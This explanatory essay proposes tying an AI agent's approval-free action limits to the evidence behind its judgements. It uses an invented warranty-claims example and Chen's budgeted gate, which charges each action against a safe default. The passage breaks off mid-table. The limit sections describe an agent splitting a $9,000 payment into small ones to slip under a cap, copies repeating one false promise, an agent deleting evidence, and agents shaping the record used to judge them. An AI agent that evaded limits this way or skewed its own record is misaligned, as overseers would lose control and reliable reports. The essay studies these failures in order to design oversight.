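# Scaling an AI agent's permitted action size to its evidential support in sparse domains

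## The proposal and a running example

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks on someone's behalf by taking actions such as issuing refunds, changing database records and sending letters. Anyone who deploys one has to decide how much it may do without a person's approval. One proposal bases that decision on the amount of data behind the agent's judgement. The running example is an imaginary manufacturer.

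The manufacturer uses an agent to settle warranty claims. Most claims concern a common kitchen appliance. Of the 20,000 past claims on it, 5,000 were invalid, for example because the customer had dropped the appliance or the warranty had expired. A few claims concern a rare industrial oven, which has had 12 so far, 3 of them invalid. The agent's *estimate* of the chance that the next claim is invalid is therefore 25% for both products. Should the manufacturer let the agent pay out the same amounts on its own for both?

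Real insurers already do something close to this. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7% of German pet insurance claims went through fully automatic processing in 2025, with uncertain cases going to human experts. In Australia, Allianz uses seven AI agents on small claims for food spoiled in a power cut, though a person still makes the final payout decision, according to its *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*. Allianz aims its automation at simple, high-volume claims, which resemble those for the kitchen appliance more than those for the oven.

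Under the proposal, the size of the action an agent may take on an estimate without approval increases with the amount of relevant data supporting that estimate, even if the estimate stays the same.

*Evidential support* is the amount of relevant data behind an estimate, as distinct from the estimate's value. *Action size* is how much an action commits: the money at stake, the number of people or systems affected, and how hard it is to undo. The *limit* is the largest action size the agent may take without approval. The oven line is a *sparse domain*, a kind of case with few relevant past observations, however much data the agent has on other kinds. Under the proposal, the agent might pay appliance claims of up to $800 and oven claims of up to $100, and refer larger claims to a claims handler. These amounts are invented, and most of the difficulty is in finding a rule to set such limits.

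### How uncertain each 25% is

The oven's 25% is a sample estimate of the long-run share of invalid claims among all the claims the oven will ever generate. With only 12 claims, chance can change the estimate a lot. One more invalid claim among the 12 would have made it 33%, and one fewer would have made it 17%. Among 20,000 claims, one more or one fewer would change it by 0.005 percentage points.

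The *standard error* measures this. It is roughly the typical distance between a sample figure and the true one across repeated samples of the same size. For a share p counted in n cases, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. That gives 0.31 percentage points for the appliance and 12.5 for the oven, about forty times as much. The textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from 24.4% to 25.6% for the appliance and from 0.5% to 49.5% for the oven.

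The oven's interval is less reliable than it looks, because the textbook method assumes a large sample. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked the method on simulated test results whose true success rates they knew. Even with 100 data points, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The method fails completely when all or none of the claims are valid. Had all 12 oven claims been valid, the formula would give a standard error of zero, which implies there is no uncertainty about the rate of bad claims. This matters because a short clean record tempts people to raise a limit. Bowyer and colleagues wrote about tests of language models, but the same arithmetic applies to the share of bad oven claims. The Wilson interval, one of the methods they recommend instead, gives the oven a range of about 9% to 53%.

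Their other recommendation is a Bayesian method. It starts with a *prior*, a spread of belief about the true rate before anyone looks at the data, and updates it on the data to get a *posterior*. Suppose the prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The posterior average is then the rate the manufacturer would get by adding two imaginary claims to the file, one valid and one invalid. For the oven, that gives 4 out of 14, or about 29%, with 95% of the belief between 9% and 54%. For the appliance, the imaginary claims barely change the average, which is 5,001 out of 20,002, or still 25.0%.

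So the choice of prior hardly matters for the appliance but matters a good deal for the oven. Someone who knew how often claims on similar ovens are invalid might start from a prior centred on 25%, which would keep the posterior average at 25%. The example assumes a prior like this so that the two lines differ only in evidential support.

### Estimate, action and limit

Thin data could be a reason to change the estimate, the action the agent chooses, or the limit someone else sets on that action. An argument for changing one of these does not necessarily support changing the others.

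Actuaries adjust a small group's estimate by pulling it towards a broader average, a method called credibility weighting. But in the warranty example, the oven's own figure is 25% and so is the average across both lines, so any blend of the two is also 25%. Any reason to treat the oven differently would have to come from something other than a better estimate.

The agent could instead keep its 25% and behave more carefully, for example by asking for a photograph, offering a repair instead of a new oven, or handing the claim to a person. This relies on the agent's own dispositions, which in current models are only loosely connected to the probabilities they state. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, gave 12 frontier models questions that nobody could answer in advance, such as whether a share price would be higher ten trading days later. Each model could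 answer, search for more information, or decline. The models committed to an answer 6.5% of the time when given only the question and 54% of the time when also given a professional-looking panel of market indicators, although the probabilities they stated barely changed. Panels of invented numbers had about the same effect as panels of real ones.

The effect was uneven, as four of the twelve models never committed under any panel. An unknowable question also differs somewhat from a thinly evidenced one, because more claims would eventually establish the oven's rate, while no amount of searching would reveal next month's share price. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an agent with a suitably modest estimate will act modestly.

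In a related finding, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, report that models differ widely in how accurate a prediction must be before they tend to act on it. They told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and recorded whether each model acted on it or handed the decision to a person. One model was equally likely to do either at an accuracy of about 53%. For others, the fitted point of equal likelihood was above 100%, meaning that they would hand over more often than not even when certain to be right. Model size did not explain the differences.

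A limit constrains the agent from outside, whatever the agent is disposed to do. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes a layer of software between the agent and the world. It prices each proposed action by how much worse things could turn out than under a *safe default*, a less committing action fixed in advance, and allows the action only if the price fits within the remaining budget. For a large refund, the safe default is a draft that waits for a human signature. This layer doesn't change how the agent chooses actions, which Chen considers an advantage because retraining is expensive and an external contract is easier to audit. The manufacturer can also set a low limit for a very capable agent, since autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, as Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025).

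A limit that grows with evidence may itself need a maximum. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) let evidence widen an agent's authority only up to a *ceiling*, which the user sets at the start and the agent's performance cannot raise. They worry that the agent often produces the record that others use to judge it. The manufacturer might let the oven limit rise from $100 as claims accumulate, but never past $2,000.

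The proposal is about the limit. It is compatible with better estimates and more careful agents, and it requires neither.

### Rival rules

Simpler rules exist, and the proposal has to do better than each of them to be worth the trouble.

One rule is to act on expected value alone. In the model that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use, handing a case to a person costs some labour, and acting wrongly costs more. The agent should act when its chance of being wrong is at most the labour cost divided by the cost of an error. If a handler's review costs $40 and a claim has a 75% chance of being valid, the agent should pay without review as long as a wrong payment would lose no more than $160, because a quarter of $160 is $40. The formula doesn't include the number of past claims, so the appliance and the oven get the same answer. The rule is appealing because the 25% is supposed to reflect everything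 the agent already knows, including its doubts.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that this threshold is the only one that minimises expected cost, provided the agent's probabilities are perfectly calibrated. This means, for example, that the agent is right in 75% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 75%. They also prove that a consistent bias in either direction raises the cost. In their experiments, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. The manufacturer can check calibration on 20,000 appliance claims but mostly can't on 12 oven claims.

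Another rule sets the limit by possible harm alone. For agents that deal with customers, *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes capping the value of any single action the agent may execute by itself, however confident it is. Anything larger goes to a human approver. A second cap covers the running total over a period, since a hundred mistaken refunds of $90 lose as much as one of $9,000. The rule ignores confidence because an agent can be confidently wrong, and a confidence threshold will never catch that. IMDA, the Singapore government agency that regulates the information and media sector, similarly wants human approval at checkpoints such as high-stakes or irreversible actions.

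With a cap of $500, the agent may pay $500 on either product. A cap low enough for the manufacturer to be comfortable about the oven will delay many routine appliance claims. The finance paper allows the cap to vary with context, so someone could set a lower one for the oven by hand, but they would probably already be looking at the thin file when they did.

The remaining alternative is to send every unfamiliar case to a person. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives a mathematical version, in which a learning agent mostly follows an ordinary algorithm and asks a mentor when a situation is unfamiliar. Under the paper's assumptions, the share of steps that need a mentor shrinks towards zero over time. *READY or Not* (2026) draws together two related lines of research: selective prediction, where a system answers some cases and abstains on the rest, and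 learning to defer, where a model chooses between predicting and passing the case on.

This rule does separate the oven from the appliance, but it doesn't account for action size. It sends both a claim for a $20 door seal and a claim for a $9,000 replacement to the handler. This hardly matters for one rare oven, since twelve reviews at $40 each cost $480. It matters more for a company with thousands of rare products, because claims on those products might together outnumber claims on the appliance.

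### Where the idea comes from

The proposal has no canonical statement. It draws on credibility weighting from insurance and on bookmakers' stake limits, which tend to be lower in thin markets. It also draws on methods from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. These methods limit how far a new way of acting may depart from a *baseline policy*, an existing way of acting with acceptable results.

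The rest comes from recent work on agent permissions. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives an informal version, in which people should oversee sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as large refunds, "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions for routine, easily reversed tasks and permissions that adapt to risk for high-stakes ones.

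Other papers from 2026 explicitly tie an agent's authority to evidence. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* defines authority levels from 0 to 4. An agent moves up after verified good performance over a minimum number of review cycles and drops automatically after a verified incident. The stated aim is to keep the agent's authority proportional to the evidence about it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* likewise treats authority as reversible and requires current evidence to keep justifying it. *PegasusAI Studio* describes a working agent for scientific computing and states the principle that "Autonomy must follow evidence". People still approve every workflow that agent submits.

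*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* comes closest to the oven example. It warns against transferring authority just because a percentage from a small sample has crossed a threshold, and notes that some failures are so rare and serious that a deployment may never collect enough cases to justify wider autonomy. Much of this is principle and design rather than measurement. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* explicitly presents its own version, "justified delegation", as a heuristic rather than an empirical law.

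These traditions rely on two kinds of evidence. Actuaries and bookmakers consider how much data they have about the thing they are estimating, such as how often oven claims are invalid. In work on permissions, what matters is mostly how much data there is on the agent's *track record*, meaning the logged outcomes of its past actions of one kind. An agent that had settled 20,000 appliance claims without a mistake would have an excellent track record on appliances but would still know very little about ovens. The proposal can cover both kinds of evidence, because the agent's error rate on oven claims is also an estimate and may also rest on 12 cases.

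## Evidential support: how much data and how relevant

Evidential support is easy to confuse with three other figures about the warranty agent: its estimate, which is a probability; its *stated confidence*, which is the number it gives when asked how sure it is; and its *accuracy*, which is how often its decisions are right. An agent with 20,000 relevant claims on file may still misread them, and an agent with 12 may get ovens right by luck or because ovens happen to resemble other products.

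### Two numbers for one belief

In 1878, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used a bag of beans to distinguish a probability from the evidence behind it. One bean from the bag is hidden under a thimble, and someone judges its colour by drawing other beans one at a time, putting each back. After two draws, one white and one black, the hidden bean seems about equally likely to be either colour. After a thousand draws, half of them white, the estimate is the same, but a person could now bet on it repeatedly with some assurance. To express the state of belief properly, Peirce wrote, "not one number but two are requisite": the probability and the amount of knowledge behind it.

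Peirce also showed why it isn't enough to subtract the evidence against a claim from the evidence for it. Drawing 20 black beans in 20 draws gives an excess of 20 black beans, and so does drawing 1,010 black and 990 white in 2,000 draws. But the first result suggests that the bag is mostly black, while the second suggests an even mixture.

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence behind an argument its *weight*, whereas the argument's probability depends on the balance of that evidence. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but in his account it always adds weight. *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a coin. Ten tosses that all land heads favour heads but carry little weight, while a thousand tosses that split evenly carry much more weight and favour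 neither side.

In 1982 the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin imagined a Miss Julie who considers bets on three tennis matches. She knows both players in match A thoroughly and expects an even contest. She knows nothing about the players in match B. She has heard that one player in match C is excellent and the other is an amateur, but not which is which. In all three matches, she gives each player a one-half probability of winning. Match A has the most evidence behind it. Julie knows more about match C than about match B, yet learning the name of the better player in match C would move her probability almost to 0 or 1.

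More evidence doesn't always reduce uncertainty. Keynes made a similar point with a quantity that might be anything from 5 to 9. New evidence could rule out 6 and 7, leaving 5, 8 and 9, which would increase the typical error of the best guess.

The same could happen with the oven. Suppose its first 12 claims were all valid and the next three were all invalid. With a prior that treats every rate as equally likely, the standard deviation of the posterior, a measure of its spread, would go from 6.7 percentage points after 12 claims to 10 after 15. A limit tied to the spread would therefore fall, even though one tied to the number of claims would rise. Lowering the limit seems right, since the manufacturer has just learned that it understood the oven less well than it thought.

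### A coin that nobody has tossed

The philosopher of science Karl Popper argued that probability could not be a degree of rational belief because that view failed to account for the weight of evidence. He published the argument in 1958 as the "paradox of ideal evidence", and Stigler (2024) reprints it in *Bayesian issues in the 1950s*. A person might give heads a probability of one half before anyone tosses a penny. After a million tosses, almost exactly half of them heads, the probability is still one half. Popper concluded that on this theory the million tosses are irrelevant and should not change the person's degree of belief, which he found startling.

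The statistician Jimmie Savage replied by letter that the two situations differ when one asks about two tosses in a row. Starting from the same flat prior, the chance that the next two tosses both land heads is 25.0% for a coin with 500 heads in 1,000 tosses and 33.3% for a coin that nobody has tossed, because a head on the first toss would be a sign that the untossed coin favours heads. That single head would raise the estimated chance of heads from 50% to 67% for the untossed coin, but only to 50.05% for the tossed one.

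The warranty example works the same way, though the gap is smaller. If the oven's prior is worth four imaginary claims, one of them invalid, its posterior average stays at 25%. The chance that its next two claims are both invalid is then 7.4%, compared with 6.3% for the appliance.

According to Stigler, Popper looked only at the average of the posterior, when the weight of the evidence lies in how tightly the posterior clusters around that average. This answers the paradox but doesn't supply an agreed unit of weight. Peden and colleagues note that none of several attempts at a formal measure has won general acceptance.

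Keynes thought that people could compare the weights of two bodies of evidence only in certain cases. The clearest case is when one body of evidence contains the other and adds to it. For example, thirteen oven claims have more weight than the first twelve alone. It is much less clear whether twelve oven claims have more weight than 400 claims on other industrial machines.

### Which past cases count

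An industrial oven is an oven, an industrial machine and a thing that cooks food. Each description puts it in a different class of past cases, and the classes can give different answers. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Suppose the manufacturer has these three files, of which the middle one is a new invention:

| Class | Past claims | Share invalid | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
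| Industrial ovens | 12 | 25% | 12.5 points |
| All industrial machines | 400 | 15% | 1.8 points |
| Kitchen appliances | 20,000 | 25% | 0.3 points |

The standard error covers only chance variation within a class, not any difference between the class and the oven. A broad class gives the closer figure on average if that difference is small enough, which for the industrial machines means below about 12 points. Above that, the mismatch adds more error than chance does in the oven's own claims. Only oven claims can show how large the difference is, and there are only 12. Actuaries blend the figures instead of choosing one.

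What counts as relevant also depends on the question. Checking whether a warranty has expired is the same for every product, so the 20,000 appliance claims are good evidence of how well the agent does it. For checking whether a cook used the wrong cleaning fluid, claims on the other industrial machines are probably better evidence.

Weight in Keynes's sense can increase as the number of cases falls. He wrote that, in terms of frequencies, weight increases when a narrower class can replace the one that contains it. Narrowing the class from 400 machines to 12 ovens loses 388 cases but uses the extra fact that this machine is an oven. If the limit depended only on the number of cases, someone could raise it by choosing a broader class. The manufacturer would do better to have someone who knows the machines choose the class before anyone calculates the limit.

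Formal systems still require this judgement. *Making decisions with evidential probability and objective Bayesian calibration inductive logics* (Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, 2023) describes a system by the philosopher Henry Kyburg that typically replaces a single probability with an interval, which narrows as data accumulate. Kyburg's rules are complex, partly because they have to select among reference classes. The paper's simulations avoid this difficulty because they use coin tosses, where the right class is obvious.

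Even within the right class, 12 claims may provide less information than 12 unrelated claims would. If four came from each of three restaurants, and each restaurant has its own habits with cleaning fluid, then the second claim from a restaurant adds less than the first. Survey statisticians account for this with an *effective sample size*, the number of unrelated cases that would be equally informative. For n cases in groups of m, it is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between cases in the same group. With ρ at 0.5, the 12 oven claims are equivalent to 4.8 unrelated ones, and the standard error rises from 12.5 points to about 20. If the appliance's 20,000 claims come from production batches with 100 claims each and a correlation of 0.05, their effective sample size is about 3,400, which is still large.

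In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested language models and older software on the diagnosis of rare diseases. Exomiser, one of the older programs, correctly diagnosed 29% of the roughly 94 patients for whom its leading candidate stood out most from the next. Adjusted for patients who shared a disease, the interval around that figure ran from 17.7% to 42.7%, about as wide as 50 unrelated patients would give.

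Data also become less relevant with age. If the manufacturer redesigned the oven's door seal last year, older claims about leaking seals have lost most of their relevance. A simple convention is to give each claim, say, 80% of the weight of one a year newer. Twelve claims spread evenly over six years then count as about 7.4 new ones.

Evidence about the agent can become outdated much faster than evidence about ovens, because a developer may replace the underlying model overnight. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) limits its conclusions to the model versions and dates tested, since an update may change both answer quality and how well stated confidence matches that quality.

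### Why a language model has no case count

The manufacturer can count the claims in its own files. But a language model also draws on its training text, which the developers of the leading commercial models don't publish. Researchers who want a count usually search a large open collection of text instead and hope it resembles the training text.

*Counting Clues* (2025) did this for medical diagnoses in a collection of nearly 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The search tool matches exact strings, so a query has to list the variants of a name, including differences in capitalization. It finds two terms together only if they are within 1,000 tokens of each other, and for very common terms it estimates the joint count.

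*LMEnt* (2025) offers a smaller, 3.6-billion-token collection with labels on each mention of a person, place or thing. About three-quarters of the subjects that had hyperlinks pointing to them had ten or fewer such links, so sparse domains are the normal case when counted by number of subjects.

Even a good count doesn't predict errors very well. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) counted how often short token sequences from questions and answers appeared in an open collection of text. When the model had to answer without a supporting passage, questions with more common wording got fewer made-up answers on average, but the counts alone were weak and noisy predictors.

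Counting mentions is also the wrong way to measure support in the oven case, because a model may have read hundreds of oven manuals without ever reading about a settled warranty claim. It will still write fluently about such claims and give a confidence estimate if asked. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* warns that such an estimate may reflect "learned rhetoric" rather than any internal uncertainty.

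### Whether models are less sure about rare subjects

There is only weak evidence that models become less sure as a subject becomes rarer, so their uncertainty may not be a reliable substitute for the missing count.

In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) gave four language models the last 30 choices of about 300 people per catalogue. Each model recommended ten items to each person and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The catalogues held about 62,000 films, 150,000 local businesses and 890,000 toys. Between 97% and 99% of the recommended films were in the catalogue, but only 39% to 51% of the toys were. Average stated confidence stayed between 67 and 86 for every model on every catalogue, so all four models were underconfident about films and overconfident about toys.

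The pattern also held within the toy catalogue. For people whose test item was one of the less popular toys, 28% of Mistral Large's recommendations were in the catalogue, compared with 52% for the others. Its confidence was nearly the same for both groups. Across 48 combinations of model, catalogue and threshold, discarding the least confident recommendations reduced the share of recommended items missing from the catalogue by at most 1.65 percentage points, and in 18 of them the share went up.

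The wording of the question may partly explain this. Ravikumar suspects that the models took "confidence" to mean how good a recommendation was, rather than whether the item was in the catalogue. Mentioning the catalogue in the prompt raised Llama's stated confidence about local businesses and lowered Claude's, although both models then recommended more businesses that were in the catalogue.

Jiang and colleagues studied rare-disease diagnosis, where errors have worse consequences. They gave models the recorded findings of 2,000 patients with confirmed rare diseases and asked for five ranked diagnoses, each with a confidence. Seven of eight small models ranked the right disease first for 33% to 41% of patients with the less rare diseases, and the eighth did so for 7%. On ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than one person in 100,000, none of the eight exceeded 4.6%. The best large model,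 DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning switched on, fell from 49.5% on the less rare diseases to 22.4% on the ultra-rare ones. Averaging by disease instead of by patient narrows the gap for the small models but doesn't close it.

Stated confidence remained far too high on the ultra-rare diseases, though it wasn't always useless. For Qwen-32B, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one about 90% of the time. But the model was right for only 4.3% of these patients, so even if it had ranked its answers perfectly, at most 43% of its most confident tenth could have been correct.

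A rare disease can still be mentioned often in text. When Jiang and colleagues compared rare and common diseases with similar frequency in text, the gap in accuracy remained about as large, though they had few such pairs. Rare diseases may be harder to diagnose from a list of findings.

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found almost no link between how rare a medical concept is and how often models invent a code for it. The study had models assign standard codes to medical terms and estimated how common each concept was from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries. The correlation between a concept's frequency and the rate of invented codes was −0.04, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse relationship. This is a reason not to treat rarity as a reliable proxy for error. But a linear correlation can miss a relationship when a few concepts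 are vastly more common than the rest, and discharge summaries may not resemble the models' training data.

Researchers can also measure a model's uncertainty from its token probabilities, the chances it assigns to each possible next token. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared token probabilities with stated confidence. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence and 0.03 to 0.11 for adjusted token probabilities.

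The difference was larger on PopQA, a question set with many obscure subjects. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a calibration error there of 0.59 for stated confidence and 0.08 for a separate predictor of whether the model knows the answer. But fitting these adjustments and predictors requires questions with known answers, and a sparse domain has few of those.

Without such help, token probabilities can be just as misleading. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined wrong answers to which small models had assigned a probability of at least 95%. In one model, Mistral-7B, the true answer typically ranked sixth among the possible next tokens for well-known subjects and 42nd for obscure ones, although the model was nearly certain of its wrong answer in both cases.

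### What the manufacturer could measure

Disagreement between models is the easiest sign of thin evidence to obtain. The manufacturer could send each oven claim to three models and look for a split verdict. A unanimous verdict is harder to interpret, because the models may have learned from much the same text. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) found that a small model and a large one agreed very closely on some contexts that had probably occurred fewer than ten times in training. Much of this agreement was reasonable, since text often repeats itself and a model can pick up the pattern from a few lines earlier. In those cases, the models relied on the passage they were given rather than on many similar examples from training.

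The distance between a new claim and past ones is a more direct signal, and it is available before anyone knows the outcome. Jiang and colleagues tested a similar signal in a program that compares a patient's findings with profiles of 8,553 known diseases. When they ranked the ultra-rare cases by the gap between the best match's score and the runner-up's, the program was right 74% to 81% of the time in the top tenth, compared with 46% when they ranked by the raw match score. The absolute accuracy levels are uncertain because the same curators worked on the patient records and the profiles. Jiang and colleagues also prove that the scores alone can't be used to tell which ranking will work better, so even this method needs cases with known outcomes.

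As a side effect, the rule also kept the program from marking any diagnosis as trustworthy for the 217 patients with only one or two recorded findings, although the program was nearly as accurate for them (19%) as for patients with eight to eleven (24%). A similar rule might delay a valid oven claim because the customer wrote a short letter.

Held-out test cases are claims with known answers that the agent hasn't seen. A claims handler could write 200 of them for the oven in a few weeks. They would be evidence of how often the agent makes mistakes, but not of how often real customers send invalid claims, and they would include only problems the handler had thought of. Real cases are better, but there may not be enough of them. Jiang and colleagues estimate that certifying 80% accuracy on the most confident tenth of ultra-rare cases would take about 26,600 such cases, and their whole collection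 has 4,780.

Logged outcomes come closest to directly measuring what the manufacturer wants to know about the ovens and the agent. But they arrive slowly, and they miss errors when customers whose claims were wrongly refused never complain. The log may also hold less evidence than it appears to. After discounting for age and for claims that come from the same restaurant, the 12 oven claims count as about three.

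The manufacturer could start from those three past cases and lower the agent's limit on an unusual claim when disagreement or distance is high. Neither signal should raise the limit, because neither adds a past case.

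## Action size: amount, reach and reversibility

A $100 limit on oven claims measures an agent's potential mistakes in dollars. This works well enough for ordinary payments, because paying an invalid $100 claim costs the manufacturer about $100, and software can read the amount before any money moves. But a warranty agent also edits records, writes to customers and decides which cases can wait, and a dollar limit can fail badly for these actions.

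### Four cases that a dollar limit gets wrong

While tidying a claim file, the agent might delete the only photographs of a burnt-out oven. No money moves, so no monetary limit would block the deletion, but the manufacturer may need those photographs in court two years later. Irreversible actions seem to be rare but not negligible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that about 8,000 of 998,481 actions (0.8%) by agents using its models appeared irreversible. Anthropic's model Claude rated each action in isolation, so the figure leaves out sequences of reversible steps that together have a permanent effect.

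Reach is separate from amount because many copies of an agent can take the same small action. Imagine that 10,000 copies each email one customer, and all of them wrongly promise that the warranty covers damage from cleaning fluid. One such email might cost the company a free repair, but 10,000 could cost millions, even though each copy sent only one message. Unlike human clerks, copies of an agent tend to make the same mistake at the same time.

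An agent can also split one large action into many small ones. With a limit of $100 per payment, it could settle a $9,000 oven claim in ninety payments. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because an agent whose payment is refused may try smaller amounts until one goes through.

Delaying an action can cost more than taking it. Suppose an oven's thermostat fails on a Friday, and the manufacturer owes the restaurant $300 for each day of lost business. The agent could order a $150 replacement immediately. If it instead drafts an order for somebody to approve on Monday, the draft commits no money, but the three-day delay costs the manufacturer $900.

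The cap on running totals described earlier would catch the ninety payments, and a list of forbidden actions would protect the photographs. The manufacturer could keep adding rules like these, but it would still have no way to tell whether deleting a photograph is a larger action than refunding $400.

### Pricing an action against its safe default

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) puts such actions on a single scale by assigning each a *toll*, the risk of taking the action minus the risk of taking its safe default.

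Only actions with side effects carry a toll, meaning actions that change something outside the agent, such as a database, a bank balance or a legal commitment, in a way that the agent can't freely and immediately undo by itself. Sending an email counts, but reasoning about whether to send it doesn't. The safe default is the least committing action that still serves the same intent, such as saving the email as a draft. The contract fixes this default in advance because otherwise the company running the agent could wait to see the toll and then name a risky default, which would make the action look less risky by comparison.

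The toll is ρ(loss if the agent acts) − ρ(loss under the default), where ρ turns an uncertain loss into a single number. One choice of ρ is the average loss. Chen's standard choice is (1/γ) log E[exp(γL)], where L is the loss and E[·] is an average over possible outcomes. This gives large losses extra weight, which increases with γ.

If a $400 claim has a 25% chance of being invalid, and paying an invalid claim loses the whole amount, the average loss is $100, but the risk with γ at 0.005 is $191. For a $40 claim with the same chance of being invalid, the risk is about $11, close to the average loss of $10. If the safe default is a draft that costs $40 of a handler's time, the toll on the $400 payment is $191 − $40 = $151.

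For the broken thermostat, acting costs $150 and waiting costs $900, so the toll is −$750. Chen rounds negative tolls up to zero, so the agent could order the part even with no budget left. This handles delay better than a dollar limit, as long as someone has estimated what waiting costs. But the default is the least committing action, which isn't always the least harmful one, and the budget doesn't count harm that occurs while a draft waits.

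Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, considers another form of inaction, in which an agent's commands are too garbled for software to read. A naive system would charge nothing for these commands. Chen calculated that in 45 of 48 combinations of business value and failure cost, a company would then be better off using an agent whose commands fail more often. Chen proposes charging a fee for each unreadable command.

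To assign defaults automatically, Chen sorts actions into seven classes in *Insuring Every Action*. The warranty examples here are invented:

| Class | Warranty example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Look up a claim | The action itself |
| Additive write | Add a note to a claim file | The action itself |
| Small payment | Issue a $50 voucher | The action itself |
| Modifying write | Change a customer's address | Record the proposed change without making it |
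| Destructive | Delete a claim file | Log the proposal |
| Large payment | Refund $400 | Draft for a person to approve |
| External commitment | Email a customer | Hand over to a person |

Actions in the top three rows have a toll of zero. The contract sets the threshold between small and large payments, and it doesn't change when the agent has a large budget left. An action that both pays money and commits an outside party counts as an external commitment, because the company can't cancel someone else's obligation on its own. The class determines the default, but the toll also depends on the amount, so a $50,000 refund has a higher toll than a $5,000 one.

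Calculating the exact toll of every action would take too long, so Chen's software layer, the *gate*, compares an upper bound on the toll with the remaining budget. If the bound fits, the gate executes the action and subtracts the bound from the budget. Otherwise it blocks the action, takes the default or asks a person. With a budget of $1,000 and a bound of $300 per refund, the agent could make three refunds, and the fourth would become a draft. The gate doesn't restore the budget when the refunds turn out to be correct.

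Chen proves that this gate keeps the total toll of all executed actions within the starting budget with probability at least 1 − δ, assuming that, with at least that probability, every upper bound is at least as large as the true toll. The proof is simple because the bounds can't add up to more than the budget and, under the assumption, each toll is at most its bound. Chen acknowledges that all the statistical difficulty is in the assumption. The guarantee also covers only the extra risk compared with the defaults, and Chen explicitly doesn't claim that the gate improves outcomes overall. For example, an agent with no safer way to do a task might stop doing it.

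### Splits and copies

Chen charges an agent for cumulative exposure so that it can't gain by splitting a payment. Let E be the total exposure so far, for example in dollars paid. The charge for each new action is the amount by which it increases some function of E. With the function E²/1000, the charge for one action of 100 is 100²/1000 = 10. If the agent takes ten actions of 10 instead, the charges rise from 0.1 for the first and 0.3 for the second to (100² − 90²)/1000 = 1.9 for the tenth, and they again total 10. If each action were charged as if it were the first, the total would be only 10 × 0.1 = 1, so splitting would reduce the charge by 90%.

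The totals match for any such function because each charge starts where the previous one ended. This equality holds only within one *underwriting boundary*, the unit over which the contract adds up exposure, such as all refunds by one company in 30 days. Losses inside the boundary must also depend on the total rather than the order or timing of the actions.

Chen tested the effect of splitting a payment by comparing a $500 refund with ten $50 coupons. The refund required a reserve of 675, while the coupons at first required none because each counted as a small payment. Adding up each customer's exposure raised the coupons' reserve to 675 as well. On its own, this would still have let the first seven coupons through on a budget of 500, since they need a reserve of only 450. Chen therefore has the gate calculate the reserve for the whole bundle before paying any of it. This works only if the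 gate can identify which coupons belong together, which is harder if the agent proposes them one at a time.

A boundary around one customer wouldn't catch the email that goes to 10,000 customers. A boundary around the whole company would catch it, but would also treat honest claims from unrelated customers as one growing exposure. Under E²/1000, the tenth of ten equal claims would then add 19 times as much to the total as the first. The manufacturer probably needs a narrow boundary for payments and a broad one for messages that make the same promise. The broad boundary could measure exposure in customers reached instead of dollars.

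The copies also have to share a budget. In an example by Chen, an agent makes a $100 refund in each of ten sessions. The refunds cost $500 if they are charged together, but nothing if they are charged separately, because each session has its own free allowance of $100. An insurer can charge them together only if it can tell that the same company controls all the sessions. This is easier for the manufacturer, which can make all 10,000 of its own copies draw on one ledger.

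### Actions that nobody can undo

The harm from a mistake depends partly on whether the agent can undo it. If the agent changes an address wrongly, it can restore the old one with little loss as long as that address is on file, but it cannot recover photographs it has permanently deleted.

Chen proves that an irreversible action has a toll above zero if it risks a larger loss than its default, no later action can close the gap, and the chosen ρ reflects the difference. Chen takes the worst case across a range of models of how the world might respond, so one plausible model in which the photographs matter is enough.

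These conditions nearly assume the conclusion, and they don't determine the size of the premium. A second part of the theorem is more useful in practice. Permitting an irreversible action increases the reserve needed for the worst single action only if the new action is riskier than any action already permitted. If the agent may already make a payment with a risk of $2,000, permitting it to delete files with a worst-case risk of $500 leaves that reserve at $2,000, although each deletion still has its own toll.

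### What the gate released in tests

Chen tested the gate in four environments by running sequences of proposed actions through it with increasing budgets. Chen measured success by the share of *authority* released, meaning the share of actions with side effects that the gate executed. In most of the environments, weightier actions counted more.

| Environment | Material | Reserve needed to release half the authority |
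|---|---|---|
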